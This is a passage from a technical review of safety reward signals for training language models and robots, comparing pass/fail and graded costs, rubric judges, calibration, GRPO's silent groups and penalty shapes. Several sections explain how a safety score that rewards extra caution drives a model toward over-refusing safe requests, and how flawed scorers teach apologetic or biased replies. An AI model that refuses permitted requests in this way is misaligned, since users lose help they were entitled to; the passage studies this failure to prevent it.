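Two years later, in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) went back to a binary classifier and used its probability as the cost. They argue that comparisons can push a safe reply over the boundary into unsafe just because another reply is even safer. In their example, five replies give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels.

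That count doesn't match the loss above, which pairs every comparison with the labels of both replies. If the less safe of two safe replies has a cost of 0, its label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5, while the comparison pushes it up with a strength of $\sigma(C_m)$, where $C_m$ is the safer reply's cost. That strength is below 0.5 as long as $C_m$ is negative, so the net push is downward. With consistent labels, then, the loss itself doesn't push safe replies above 0, although a trained model can still make mistakes.

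Pandit and colleagues found many such mistakes. On 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF test data, the original cost model flagged all 534 unsafe replies but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A classifier they trained on the Safe RLHF training data flagged only 22 safe replies and missed 8 unsafe ones. The original model's accuracy here was 58%, far below the 85% or more that Dai and colleagues reported. A misplaced zero point could explain the pattern, and the model might still have ranked the replies well. Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to alarming words. For example, the original model flagged a reply that told a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith.

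They then trained language models with each cost model and two ways of enforcing the limit: Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier, and a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. The table shows the share of replies that human evaluators judged safe.

| Cost model | Adjustable multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, trained on comparisons and labels | 64.0% | 70.3% |
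| Binary classifier | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The classifier did better with either method, but in Dai and colleagues' experiment the classifier did worse. The training data may explain the reversal. For these runs, the new classifier learned from 2,500 examples chosen to include jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training) and harmless replies with alarming words. The test prompts came from the same collection. The experiment therefore shows that a scorer trained on well-chosen pass/fail labels can beat one trained on comparisons from a different dataset, but not which kind of label is better. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier does not capture degrees of harm.

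### A language model with a rubric

A developer can also skip the training of a scorer and give a language model written instructions. The 1-to-5 grades of Latif and colleagues come from Claude Opus 4.8 with a rubric. Between no substantive harmful assistance at 1 and complete fulfilment at 5, the levels are:

- **2:** essentially a refusal, but with a minor risky detail.
- **3:** partial help that is incomplete, vague or not directly usable.
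- **4:** substantial and mostly usable help with minor gaps.

Tone doesn't count under the rubric, so a cheerful refusal gets a 1 and reluctant but real instructions get a 4 or 5. If a call to the judge fails, the program that made the call assigns a grade of 5, so an error never leads to a reward. The program also shortens long texts to the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters, so the judge can miss harmful content in the middle.

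These grades measure how completely a reply fulfils the request, not how bad the consequences would be. A complete insult and a working piece of malware both get a 5, while half a recipe for a weapon gets a 3. Like the Safe RLHF costs, the grades come closest to measuring severity when they compare replies to the same prompt. A rubric for comparing replies to different prompts would also have to grade the harm the request aims at.

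Latif and colleagues used the grades to improve the safety of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. Their main method, evolution strategies, made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored each on a few prompts and moved the model towards the copies with higher rewards. In one version they also pulled the model back towards its original weights, which they call anchoring. They also ran GRPO with the same rubric.

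| Model | Reward in training | Unsafe replies in the test | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies | below 0.80 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with anchoring | below 0.80 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 0.855 | 15.2% | 88.0% |

Only the anchored version was clearly safer than the original model. GRPO reached the highest reward in training but hardly changed the test result, possibly because the training prompts came with safety instructions and the test prompts did not. GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts and 19,200 replies, while the other two trained on 30 prompts and 90,000 replies, so the table doesn't show which method is better.

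The same judge also scored the test, using a pass/fail version of the training rubric, so the improvement may partly reflect that judge's preferences. Every method used the five-level reward and had only one training run. The study therefore shows that a rubric grade can work as a reward, but not that five levels work better than two.

### Testing calibration

A scorer that outputs probabilities is calibrated if those probabilities match how often violations occur. For example, 80% of the replies scored 0.8 should be violations. Calibration matters whenever a developer treats the score as a probability, such as when multiplying it by a severity or estimating a violation rate.

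To test it, the developer collects fresh labels, sorts the replies into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the actual share of violations. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|v_b - p_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of replies in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $v_b$ is the share of violations in the bin and $p_b$ is its average score. An invented test of 1,000 replies might look like this:

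| Average score | Replies | Violations | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |

The ECE is only 0.04 because most replies are in the two accurate bins. But in the middle bin, where many developers would put a threshold, the scorer's risk estimate is 20 points too high, so it helps to check each bin as well as the average.

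The replies used to calibrate the classifier should come from the model in training. Suppose half the replies in the calibration data were violations, but the model breaks the rule only once in fifty replies. If the violations and safe replies are otherwise of the same kinds as in that data, a reply scored 0.9 has about a 16% chance of being a violation, rather than 90%. That chance changes again as training makes violations rarer, so testing the calibration once at the start isn't enough.

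If a scorer is badly calibrated, the developer can fit a curve that converts its scores to the observed rates of violations. A rising curve keeps the replies in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking. Even a perfectly calibrated scorer may not rank violations by severity. A scorer that gives 0.99 to minor and severe violations alike is well calibrated if 99% of the replies with that score are violations.

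### Testing the ranking among violations

Overall accuracy can hide a poor ranking too. Suppose a test set has 50 safe replies, 25 minor violations and 25 severe ones, and the scorer ranks every violation above every safe reply but orders the violations at random. Of the 3,125 pairs that differ in severity, 2,500 contain a safe reply, and the scorer orders all of those correctly. The other 625 pair a minor violation with a severe one, and it gets about half of them right by chance. It therefore orders about 90% of the pairs correctly, although it can't tell a severe violation from a minor one.

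Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. Their scorer takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the scorer. The table compares it with two moderation models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, and with Llama 3.1, a general language model. The F1 scores are for classifying replies in *BeaverTails*, and the last column shows the share of reply pairs from the Safe RLHF data that each model ordered correctly by safety.

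| Scorer | F1 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.839 | 59.4% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.803 | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.762 | 64.2% |
| Configurable reward model | 0.911 | 76.3% |

Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, so the moderation models ranked replies only a little better than chance. Llama 3.1 was the worst classifier of the four but ranked replies better than both moderation models. A developer who chose a scorer by its F1 score would have picked Llama Guard over Llama 3.1 and got worse rankings.

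Jiang and colleagues trained their model on both labels and ordered pairs. Many of the pairs use the same conversation with two different policies. A language model lists kinds of violation within a category, ranks them by severity, and writes looser policies that ban only the worst few and stricter ones that ban more. The same reply should look less safe under the stricter policy. Because the rewritten policies don't always follow the intended order, the team kept a pair only if it was statistically clear that the stricter policy caught at least 95% of what the looser one caught. In a version without the other main addition to the training data, the strictness pairs raised the share of correctly ordered replies from 66.1% to 76.6%. The final model had also trained on comparisons from the Safe RLHF data, which the moderation models had not, and this partly explains its lead in the last column.

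The better ranking seems to have helped in training. Jiang and colleagues adapted a language model to five content policies with a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, using each scorer's output multiplied by a helpfulness score as the reward. Training with their scorer led to safer and more helpful replies than training with Llama Guard under all five policies. (Llama Guard's results for two of the policies are identical, which may be a copying error.) Training with Llama 3.1 as the scorer led to even safer replies than training with theirs, but less helpful ones. All three rewards were continuous, so the experiment compares the quality of graded scorers but doesn't compare them with a pass/fail signal.

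Before using a graded reward, a developer can test the ranking directly:

1. **Collect violations only.** They should come from the model in training and include every severity level.
2. **Ask people which of two violations is worse.** The annotators should not see the scores. Pairs from the same prompt and pairs from different prompts need separate results.
3. **Count the pairs that the scorer orders correctly.** The useful reference points are 50%, which is chance, and the rate at which two people agree.
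4. **Check how the result depends on the gap between scores.** If people can't confirm small differences, the reward should treat them as ties.

A scorer that ranks violations by severity well only within a prompt works for GRPO but not for a budget that adds up severity across prompts. If it ranks them no better than chance even within a prompt, a graded reward would mostly reflect the scorer's confidence rather than their severity. The developer can then either train a better scorer on severity labels or apply a threshold to the existing scorer to get a pass/fail signal.

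## How much the model learns from each sample

Applying a threshold to a scorer removes small, unreliable differences between replies. It also leaves more groups in which every reward is equal, and GRPO learns nothing from those. Suppose each reply to a prompt has a chance $p$ of being a violation, independently of the others, and a group has $G$ replies. The chance that all of them pass or all of them fail is

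$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls a group silent when all its replies get the same reward. With 8 replies per prompt and a violation rate of $p$, under 1% of groups are silent at $p = 0.5$, 66% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.01. As training makes violations rarer, fewer groups give the model anything to learn from.

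| Chance of a violation | No violations | One | Two to seven | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 27.9% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

Real prompts vary in $p$, which makes silent groups more common than the average suggests. If every prompt had a 5% chance of a violation, 66% of groups would be silent. If nine prompts in ten never led to a violation and the tenth did so half the time, the average would still be 5%, but 90% of groups would be silent. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that variation between prompts can't lower the share of silent groups. In its measurements on school math problems, with two answers per problem, the average success rate implied that 56% of groups would be silent, but 90% were, because the model never solved most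 of the problems and always solved many of the others. Safety training can be just as lopsided. Lee and colleagues found that 92% of groups for harmful prompts were silent with a binary reward, compared with 70–75% when the reward was the judge's probability.

A group whose samples all get the same reward can still change the model if the developer penalizes drift from the starting model. The penalty is then the only part of the update left, as *ExTra* (2026) shows. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents and found that the part of the update driven by reward shrank as the rewards in a group became more alike, while the part from the penalty and a similar term stayed about the same. So if violations are rare and the starting model was less safe than the current one, most updates on harmful prompts may pull the model slightly back towards its old behavior.

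### One group worked by hand

Suppose seven of eight replies pass and one fails. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8 \approx 0.33$. Each pass gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.875)/0.33 \approx +0.38$, and the failure gets $(0 - 0.875)/0.33 \approx -2.65$.

Now suppose the passes are four refusals with severity 0 and three safe overviews with severity 1, on the same 0-to-7 scale. The failure is either a minor leak with severity 3 or full harmful help with severity 7. The table shows the advantages when the reward is the negative of the severity.

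| Reply | Pass/fail | Graded, failure is a minor leak | Graded, failure is full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refusal | +0.38 | +0.77 | +0.56 |
| Each safe overview | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.11 |
| The failure | −2.65 | −2.32 | −2.59 |

The graded signal separates the refusals from the overviews and makes the overviews less likely when the failure is only a leak. It hardly separates the leak from full help. In a group of eight, an advantage can be at most $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ from zero, and a lone failure already reaches that limit under a pass/fail signal, so grading its severity can't move its advantage any further from zero.

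GRPO can distinguish violations by severity only when a group contains at least two of them. In a group with six refusals, one leak and one reply that gives full harmful help, the leak gets an advantage of −0.73 and the full help gets −2.41, whereas a pass/fail signal would give both −1.73. But at a violation rate of 5%, fewer than 6% of groups contain two or more violations, and at 1% almost none do. Late in training, when violations are rare, a severity scale therefore mostly adds comparisons between safe replies, which also affect the final policy.

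### How dividing by the spread amplifies noise

Those comparisons are useful only if the scorer's differences are real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as the true value of a reply plus a random error, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$. If the errors have variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the rewards in a group is about

$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \operatorname{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

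GRPO divides by $\sigma_r$, which stretches tiny differences between replies to the same spread as large ones.

Suppose a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. In a group of eight replies with one clear violation, the true scores might have a standard deviation of 0.3, so noise makes up less than 1% of the variance. If all eight replies are safe, that standard deviation might be only 0.01, so noise makes up 80%. GRPO gives both groups equal weight. When 1% of replies are violations, there are about twelve all-safe groups for every group with a violation. All-safe groups produce no update under a pass/fail signal, but under a graded signal each produces a full-sized update that is mostly noise.

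Random errors partly cancel out over many groups, but consistent errors add up. For example, if a scorer rates short or apologetic replies slightly too high, the model learns to write them.

The same paper reports training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using a reward model learned from comparisons, which produces dense and noisy scores. Leaving out the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 57.0% to 61.2%. It made little difference on math problems with exact pass/fail rewards. The experiment didn't involve harm, but the calculation applies to any noisy score.

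### Variants that skip the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which uses only the difference between each reply's reward and the group average, $A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)$. It also removes an adjustment for the length of the reply. RLOO, an older leave-one-out method, compares each reply's reward with the average of the others. Bay and Yearick show that RLOO gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor. DAPO, another popular variant, keeps the division by the standard deviation.

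For the group of eight above, the advantages without the division are:

| Reply | Pass/fail | Graded, failure is a minor leak | Graded, failure is full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refusal | +0.13 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Each safe overview | +0.13 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| The failure | −0.88 | −2.25 | −5.75 |

Full harmful help is now penalized more than twice as strongly as the leak, even though each is the only failure in its group. Small differences between safe replies also stay small. But the scale matters again, because doubling every severity doubles every advantage. The developer has to choose the spacing between levels more carefully and may have to adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

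With a pass/fail signal, skipping the division has a drawback, because it reduces the weight of prompts where violations are rare. Bay and Yearick show that the update from a group with $k$ passes is proportional to

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it, if the contrast between passing and failing replies stays the same. A group with one failure in eight therefore produces an update 66% as large as an evenly split group with the division, but only 44% as large without it. In their simulation of 6,000 math prompts, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. Those prompts had rare successes rather than rare failures, but the formula treats the two alike. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this extra weight a bias. In harm training it may be welcome, because it keeps attention on violations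 that the model commits only occasionally.

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also keep a model from learning one part of a combined reward. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division, the model never learned the format, although its accuracy was almost the same.

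The division is therefore easier to justify for a reliable pass/fail signal than for a noisy graded one. A developer who wants updates of a steady size can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group with nearly equal scores doesn't get the same weight as one with a serious violation.

### Finding the step at fault

In a task with many steps, a single label may cover the entire sequence of situations and actions, called a trajectory. If a robot breaks a rule somewhere in 1,000 steps, a failure label doesn't show which step to change.

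Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, recover a cost for each step from pass/fail labels. Their method assumes that a violation can't be undone, so a trajectory that has failed stays failed. For each step $t$, a neural network estimates a factor $q_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the trajectory has not yet broken the rule, and training fits this product to the labels. The cost of a step is

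$$c_t = -\log q_t$$

For example, factors of 0.99, 0.40 and 0.98 give the trajectory a 39% chance of passing. The costs are 0.01, 0.92 and 0.02, so the second step accounts for nearly all of the total. The network can learn to assign costs this way because harmful steps occur mainly in trajectories that fail, while harmless steps also occur in trajectories that pass.

The policy then trains under a budget for the total cost. The developer chooses the share $d$ of trajectories that should pass, and the budget is $-\log d$, or about 0.105 for a share of 90%. If the average total cost stays within this budget, the average estimated chance of passing is at least $d$. This guarantee depends on accurate estimates, so the method keeps collecting labels during training for the trajectories whose total cost is most uncertain.

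Low and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated robot tasks. Each unsafe step adds 1 to a trajectory's cost, and the trajectory fails if its cost exceeds 25. Their method was given neither the costs nor the limit. They compared it with a simple network that estimates both from the same kind of labels, and with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that is given the true costs and the limit. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost over eight training runs was at most 25.

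| Method | Information | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | true cost of every step | 7 of 12 |
| Simple network | pass/fail labels | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | pass/fail labels | 12 of 12 |
| Simple network | labels for 1,000 trajectories | 2 of 12 |
| TraCeS | labels for 1,000 trajectories | 12 of 12 |

Without the cap of 1,000 labeled trajectories, TraCeS used about 2,600 to 8,800, depending on the task. It earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 11 of the 12 tasks, so it achieved part of its safety by giving up performance. The cap lowered the reward further on some tasks, including one walking task where it fell from 2,211 to 1,657.

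These counts make the labels look sparser than they were. In the main experiments, each trajectory got a label every 5 or 20 steps, so a 1,000-step run labeled every 20 steps had 50 labels rather than one. If a robot passes at step 20 and fails at step 40, those labels show roughly where the failure occurred. Low and colleagues also pretrained the network on existing data, and the counts exclude the labels used for this. Without pretraining, the average cost stayed within the limit on all four tasks they tried, but the robots earned less reward.

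The estimated costs tend to peak near the step where the total passes 25 and the label changes, but each of the 25 earlier unsafe steps contributed just as much to the failure. Low and colleagues therefore describe the estimates as a useful substitute for the true costs rather than a reconstruction of them.

A simulator supplied the labels in all these tests. In a small additional study, a person watched 100 trajectories per training run and marked whether a robot fell over. The robot trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 for the RLSF algorithm of Chirra and colleagues and 10 for the simple network. This result favors TraCeS, but 30 runs are too few to show much. None of the experiments used language models.

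### Remedies for sparse labels and their costs

The most direct remedy is to sample more replies per prompt. Bay and Yearick calculate that when half the replies are violations, GRPO needs 11 replies per prompt for its average update to reach 95% of the size it would have with an unlimited group. It needs 36 at a violation rate of 10% and 69 at 5%. When Nie and colleagues raised the group size from 4 to 8 in their math experiment, accuracy after the same number of training steps rose from 28.4% to 81.7%.

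For rare violations, though, larger groups help only if the total number of replies grows too. At a violation rate of 1%, 6,400 replies contain about 64 violations, whether they are split into 800 groups of 8 or 100 groups of 64. The model can learn from about 62 of the groups of 8, but only about 47 of the groups of 64.

Harder prompts produce more violations from the same number of replies. If jailbreaks raise the violation rate from 1% to 20%, the share of useful groups rises from 8% to 83%. The developer has to keep finding new jailbreaks as the model improves, and these may not resemble ordinary requests. Training on them can also make the model refuse too often, unless the data include harmless prompts that look similar.

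Developers can also choose prompts by how much their rewards vary. The method in *RAGEN-2* ranks prompts by reward variance before each update and trains only on the highest-ranked ones, which improved performance in planning, math, web navigation and coding. It suits graded signals because it removes prompts whose samples all get nearly or exactly the same reward. The variance has to be calculated from the raw scores, before they are divided by their standard deviation.

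*DAPO* (2025) drops groups whose replies all get the same reward and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. Adding this step to an already improved version of GRPO raised the score on a math competition from 42 to 50. The rarer violations are, the more replies the model has to write for each useful group of 8: about 24 if 5% of replies are violations, and about 104 if 1% are. With a graded signal, rewards are seldom exactly equal, so the rule instead needs to drop groups whose rewards differ by less than a set minimum.

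Dropping groups in which every reply gets the same score also changes which prompts the model trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that, with a fixed group size, this discards very easy and very hard prompts most often, which shifts training towards prompts of medium difficulty. In harm training, the discarded prompts would include those on which the model fails only once in a hundred tries. *Reinforce-Ada* instead adapts the number of samples to each prompt, drawing more replies for prompts that rarely produce a mix of scores.

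*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) provides some evidence against dropping groups. In its experiment, the method used more compute and held back accuracy after about 75 steps. The paper's explanation is that the method can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and keep the wrong ones. But DAPO removes whole groups, so the experiment may have tested a different rule.

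Nie and colleagues avoid silent groups by giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, instead of using the group average. This raised accuracy from 28.4% to 73.8% with groups of 4, and from 81.7% to 85.8% with groups of 8. But most of the silent groups in their training log contained only failures, which showed the model what to avoid. When violations are rare, almost all silent groups contain only passes, and rewarding those mostly reinforces what the model already does, including any unnecessary refusals.

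Finally, a developer can grade only the failures. Every safe reply gets the same reward, and violations lose more the worse they are. This removes the noise from comparing safe replies and any extra reward for refusing. It helps most early in training, when violations are common. At a violation rate of 90%, 43% of groups contain only failures, and the model can still learn from them because a minor leak earns more reward than full harmful help. At a rate of 1%, the model still learns nothing from groups that contain only safe replies, so the developer still needs more samples or harder prompts.

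## How far from the line the trained model settles

Even when all safe replies earn the same reward, a policy keeps some distance from the threshold on average, because its replies vary and some would otherwise cross it. The distance depends on the shape of the penalty, as a toy model with invented numbers shows.

Each output has a distance from the threshold, positive if the output is safe and negative if it is a violation. Training changes only the policy's average distance, $m$. Its outputs are normally distributed around $m$ with standard deviation $s$, the spread. Helpfulness falls by $k$ for each unit increase in distance, because more cautious replies leave out more of what the user asked for. Training moves the policy to a resting point, where a little more caution would reduce helpfulness by as much as it reduces penalties.

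### Penalties that start at the threshold

With a pass/fail signal, every violation costs the same amount, $L$. The resting point satisfies

$$\frac{L}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) = k$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The left side is the penalty saved per unit of extra caution, which depends on how many outputs lie right at the threshold. With $L = 10$, $k = 1$ and $s = 1$, the policy settles at $m \approx 1.66$, and 4.8% of its outputs are violations.

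The margin here comes from the policy's randomness. If the spread falls from 1 to 0.1, the policy settles 0.27 from the threshold, because it can stay close without crossing often. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 moves the policy only from 1.66 to 2.72, because few outputs are left near the threshold for the penalty to act on.

Far past the threshold, almost every output already receives the full penalty, so going further adds almost nothing to it. In the example, a policy that can go 8 units past the threshold does better there than at its safe resting point.

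A graded penalty can instead grow with the depth of the violation, by $a$ per unit, starting from zero at the threshold. One more unit of caution then makes every violation one unit shallower, which saves $a$ times the violation rate. At the resting point, this saving equals $k$, so

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{k}{a}$$

With $a = 10$, 10% of outputs are violations, regardless of the spread. The policy still produces small violations because the penalty for them is almost zero. However, if $a$ is larger than $k$, going far past the threshold never increases the net reward.

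A penalty can combine a step with a slope, giving a fixed amount for any violation plus an amount that grows with its depth. A developer can also start the slope on the safe side of the line, which creates a buffer. The table compares these penalties for $k = 1$.

| Penalty | Average distance, $s=1$ | Violations, $s=1$ | Average distance, $s=0.1$ | Violations, $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 10 per violation | 1.66 | 4.8% | 0.27 | 0.3% |
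| Slope of 10 from the threshold | 1.28 | 10% | 0.13 | 10% |
| Step plus slope, 10 each | 1.87 | 3.1% | 0.27 | 0.3% |
| Slope of 10 from one unit before the threshold | 2.28 | 1.1% | 1.13 | almost none |

When the spread is small, the slope adds almost nothing to the step's margin, but it still penalizes deep violations more than shallow ones. Only the buffer keeps a wide margin as the policy becomes more predictable. A flat penalty that starts one unit before the line would also keep that margin, so the margin comes from where the penalty starts rather than from its grading.

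### Exact and quadratic penalties

Optimization theory has an older version of this result for problems without randomness. Suppose the policy can go past the threshold by exactly $v$ units and gains $kv$ in helpfulness. If the penalty is $av$ and $a$ exceeds $k$, every crossing is a net loss, so the best policy stops exactly at the threshold. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because a finite weight gives the same solution as a strict rule.

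A quadratic penalty of $\tfrac{a}{2}v^2$ is not exact. It is almost flat near the threshold, so a small enough violation always adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. The policy settles where the marginal penalty $av$ equals the marginal reward $k$, which is 0.1 units past the threshold if $a = 10$ and $k = 1$. A larger $a$ moves the policy closer to the threshold, but no finite $a$ moves it all the way there.

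Randomness in the policy's outputs makes the difference less sharp but doesn't remove it. Under the linear penalty, the violation rate stays at $k/a$, but the violations become shallower as the spread shrinks. Under the quadratic penalty with a spread of 0.1, the policy's average lies 0.09 units past the threshold, and 82% of its outputs are slight violations. In one walking task of Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, for example, the cost signal is the square of how far a foot enters a hazard. They point out that grazing the edge adds less to the signal than landing fully inside. A foot a tenth of the way in adds a hundredth as much as one at the center.

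The fixed penalty that Pandit and colleagues used for language models comes from the theory of exact penalties and grows in proportion to the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. They prove that this excess is at most $\epsilon$ if the penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The reasoning is that a policy's penalty would not exceed the reward it could gain. With rewards between 0 and 10, a weight of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. If rewards can also go down to −10, the possible gain is 20, so the same reasoning gives a weight of 200. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by experiment rather than from this formula. The bound applies only to the average cost, not to individual replies.

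### Why a safety score can lead to refusals

Some graded signals also reward distance on the safe side. Suppose a score adds $b$ for each unit of distance, however safe the output already is. The policy's total is then $(b-k)m$, which doesn't peak at any intermediate distance. If $b$ is larger than $k$, the policy becomes as cautious as it can, and if $b$ is smaller, it ignores safety. A slight change in $b$ can therefore switch the policy from one extreme to the other.

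For a language model, the most cautious output is usually a refusal. In the earlier example with four replies, refusing became the best choice once the severity penalty was heavy enough, even though the safe overview broke no rule. A safety score can therefore cause over-refusal even when the scorer makes no mistakes. If the harm score is the only reward, $k$ is zero and any slope on the safe side is enough to push the model toward refusal. GRPO makes this worse by rescaling small differences between safe replies so that they count as much as large ones.

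A cost budget can stop the model from drifting further from the line, because the multiplier on the cost falls when the average cost is under budget. But if safe outputs have negative costs, very safe outputs can offset violations in the average, so the model can meet the budget and still produce violations. It is simpler to stop rewarding extra distance once an output reaches the threshold, by grading only the failures, or once it reaches the edge of a chosen buffer.

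A pass/fail signal can also make a policy more cautious than necessary if its scorer is noisy. In the toy example with a spread of 1, random scorer errors with a standard deviation of 1 would move the policy from 1.66 to 2.04, because the scorer would penalize some safe outputs and the policy would move farther from the line to avoid those penalties. This effect is limited, unlike that of a score that always rewards extra distance.

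In practice, scores often flatten out instead of rising steadily. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes robot safety scores learned by a neural network from safe/unsafe labels. These scores jump almost like a step at the boundary between safe and unsafe, while a smoother score distinguishes safer actions from riskier ones. A score that is flat on the safe side does little to push the policy toward refusing, but it also can't show that the policy is getting closer to the boundary.

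### A robot arm with a buffer

These predictions are easier to test on robots, because researchers can measure distance. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a goal past two pillars. The pillars had the same basic layout in every run but drifted by up to 15 mm, and the arm's policy received no information about their current position or size. The arm lost 0.2 points for every step inside a pillar. It also lost 0.05 points for every step of the task, which favored short paths.

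Hao then added a graded penalty that rose quadratically from zero at the outer edge of an 80 mm buffer to 1.5 at the pillar's surface. For comparison, other arms trained with a much larger collision penalty and no buffer. In the table, clearance is the average closest distance to a pillar, and safe success means reaching the goal without a collision. The arms trained on pillars with a radius of 30 mm.

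| Penalty | Clearance | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision, 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision, 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision, 0.2, with graded buffer | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the collision penalty 50 times as large did not double the clearance. The buffer had a much larger effect, and Hao found the same pattern with two other learning algorithms. In the toy model, raising the flat penalty by the same factor, from 10 to 500, also less than doubles the margin, from 1.66 to 3.25.

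The arms also settled inside the buffer rather than at its edge, as expected with a quadratic penalty. With buffers of 40, 60, 80 and 100 mm, the clearances were about 25, 37, 47 and 57 mm. The developer therefore has to make the buffer wider than the clearance needed.

The buffer made no clear difference to safe success when the pillars were the same size as in training, but it helped when they were larger. A policy with a thin margin can therefore look as safe as one with a wider margin in tests that match its training, yet fail when conditions change. The buffer also lengthened the path from 0.48 to 0.57 m. When Hao doubled the weight of the graded penalty, 3 of 10 arms never learned to reach the goal.

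These results come from one simulated task in which, unusually, the arm could pass through a pillar and still succeed. This made collisions less consequential and probably exaggerated the failures without the buffer. Hao also did not test a pass/fail penalty that started 80 mm from the pillars, so the experiment can't separate the effect of grading the penalty from the effect of starting it early.

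### AutoCost and the cost of getting closer

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding hazardous areas. The robots still entered these areas occasionally, even with the cost budget set to zero. This happened with both PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty weight, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts each update to keep the policy within its budget.

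They then tried costs that applied before the robot reached a hazard. One charged for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard, in proportion to the distance covered:

$$c_t = \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\; 0)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest hazard after step $t$. A pass/fail version gave a penalty of 1 for any step that did not increase the distance and 0 otherwise. A third version left out the maximum, so moving away from the hazard gave a negative penalty.

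| Cost | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a hazard | violations remained | violations remained |
| Getting closer, graded | quickly no violations, reward ruined | almost no violations, good reward |
| Getting closer, pass/fail | no violations, very low reward | almost no violations, very low reward |
| Getting closer, with credit for moving away | violations remained | violations remained |

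The pass/fail version made the robots about as safe as the graded one, so starting the signal early was enough by itself to reduce violations. For PPO-Lagrangian, grading mainly helped preserve the reward. This makes sense because the graded signal only slightly penalizes a small approach on the way to a goal, while the pass/fail signal applies the full penalty.

The same graded cost ruined CPO's reward. He et al. attribute the difference to the design of the algorithms. In another of their tests, a budget below zero made CPO optimize only for the constraint, while PPO-Lagrangian still traded cost against reward. Penalizing every move toward a hazard, with a budget of zero, probably had a similar effect, because a robot can rarely reach its goals without making such moves.

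The version with credits failed because steps towards and away from hazards cancel out over a whole run, so the total is the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot could cross a hazard and leave again without raising the total.

He and colleagues describe the usual cost as a 0/1 signal, but their appendix defines the cost of a hazard as the depth of the intrusion, which starts at zero on the boundary. If the experiment used that formula, the toy model would predict the remaining violations, because the cost rises gradually from zero. However, violations also remained in tasks with solid pillars, where the cost was either 0 or 1.

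Another explanation is that the robots did not learn to predict rare costs well. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), robots with sparse costs underestimated them early in training and so exceeded their budget. A policy that still commits violations may therefore still be learning, rather than having settled where the penalty balances the reward.

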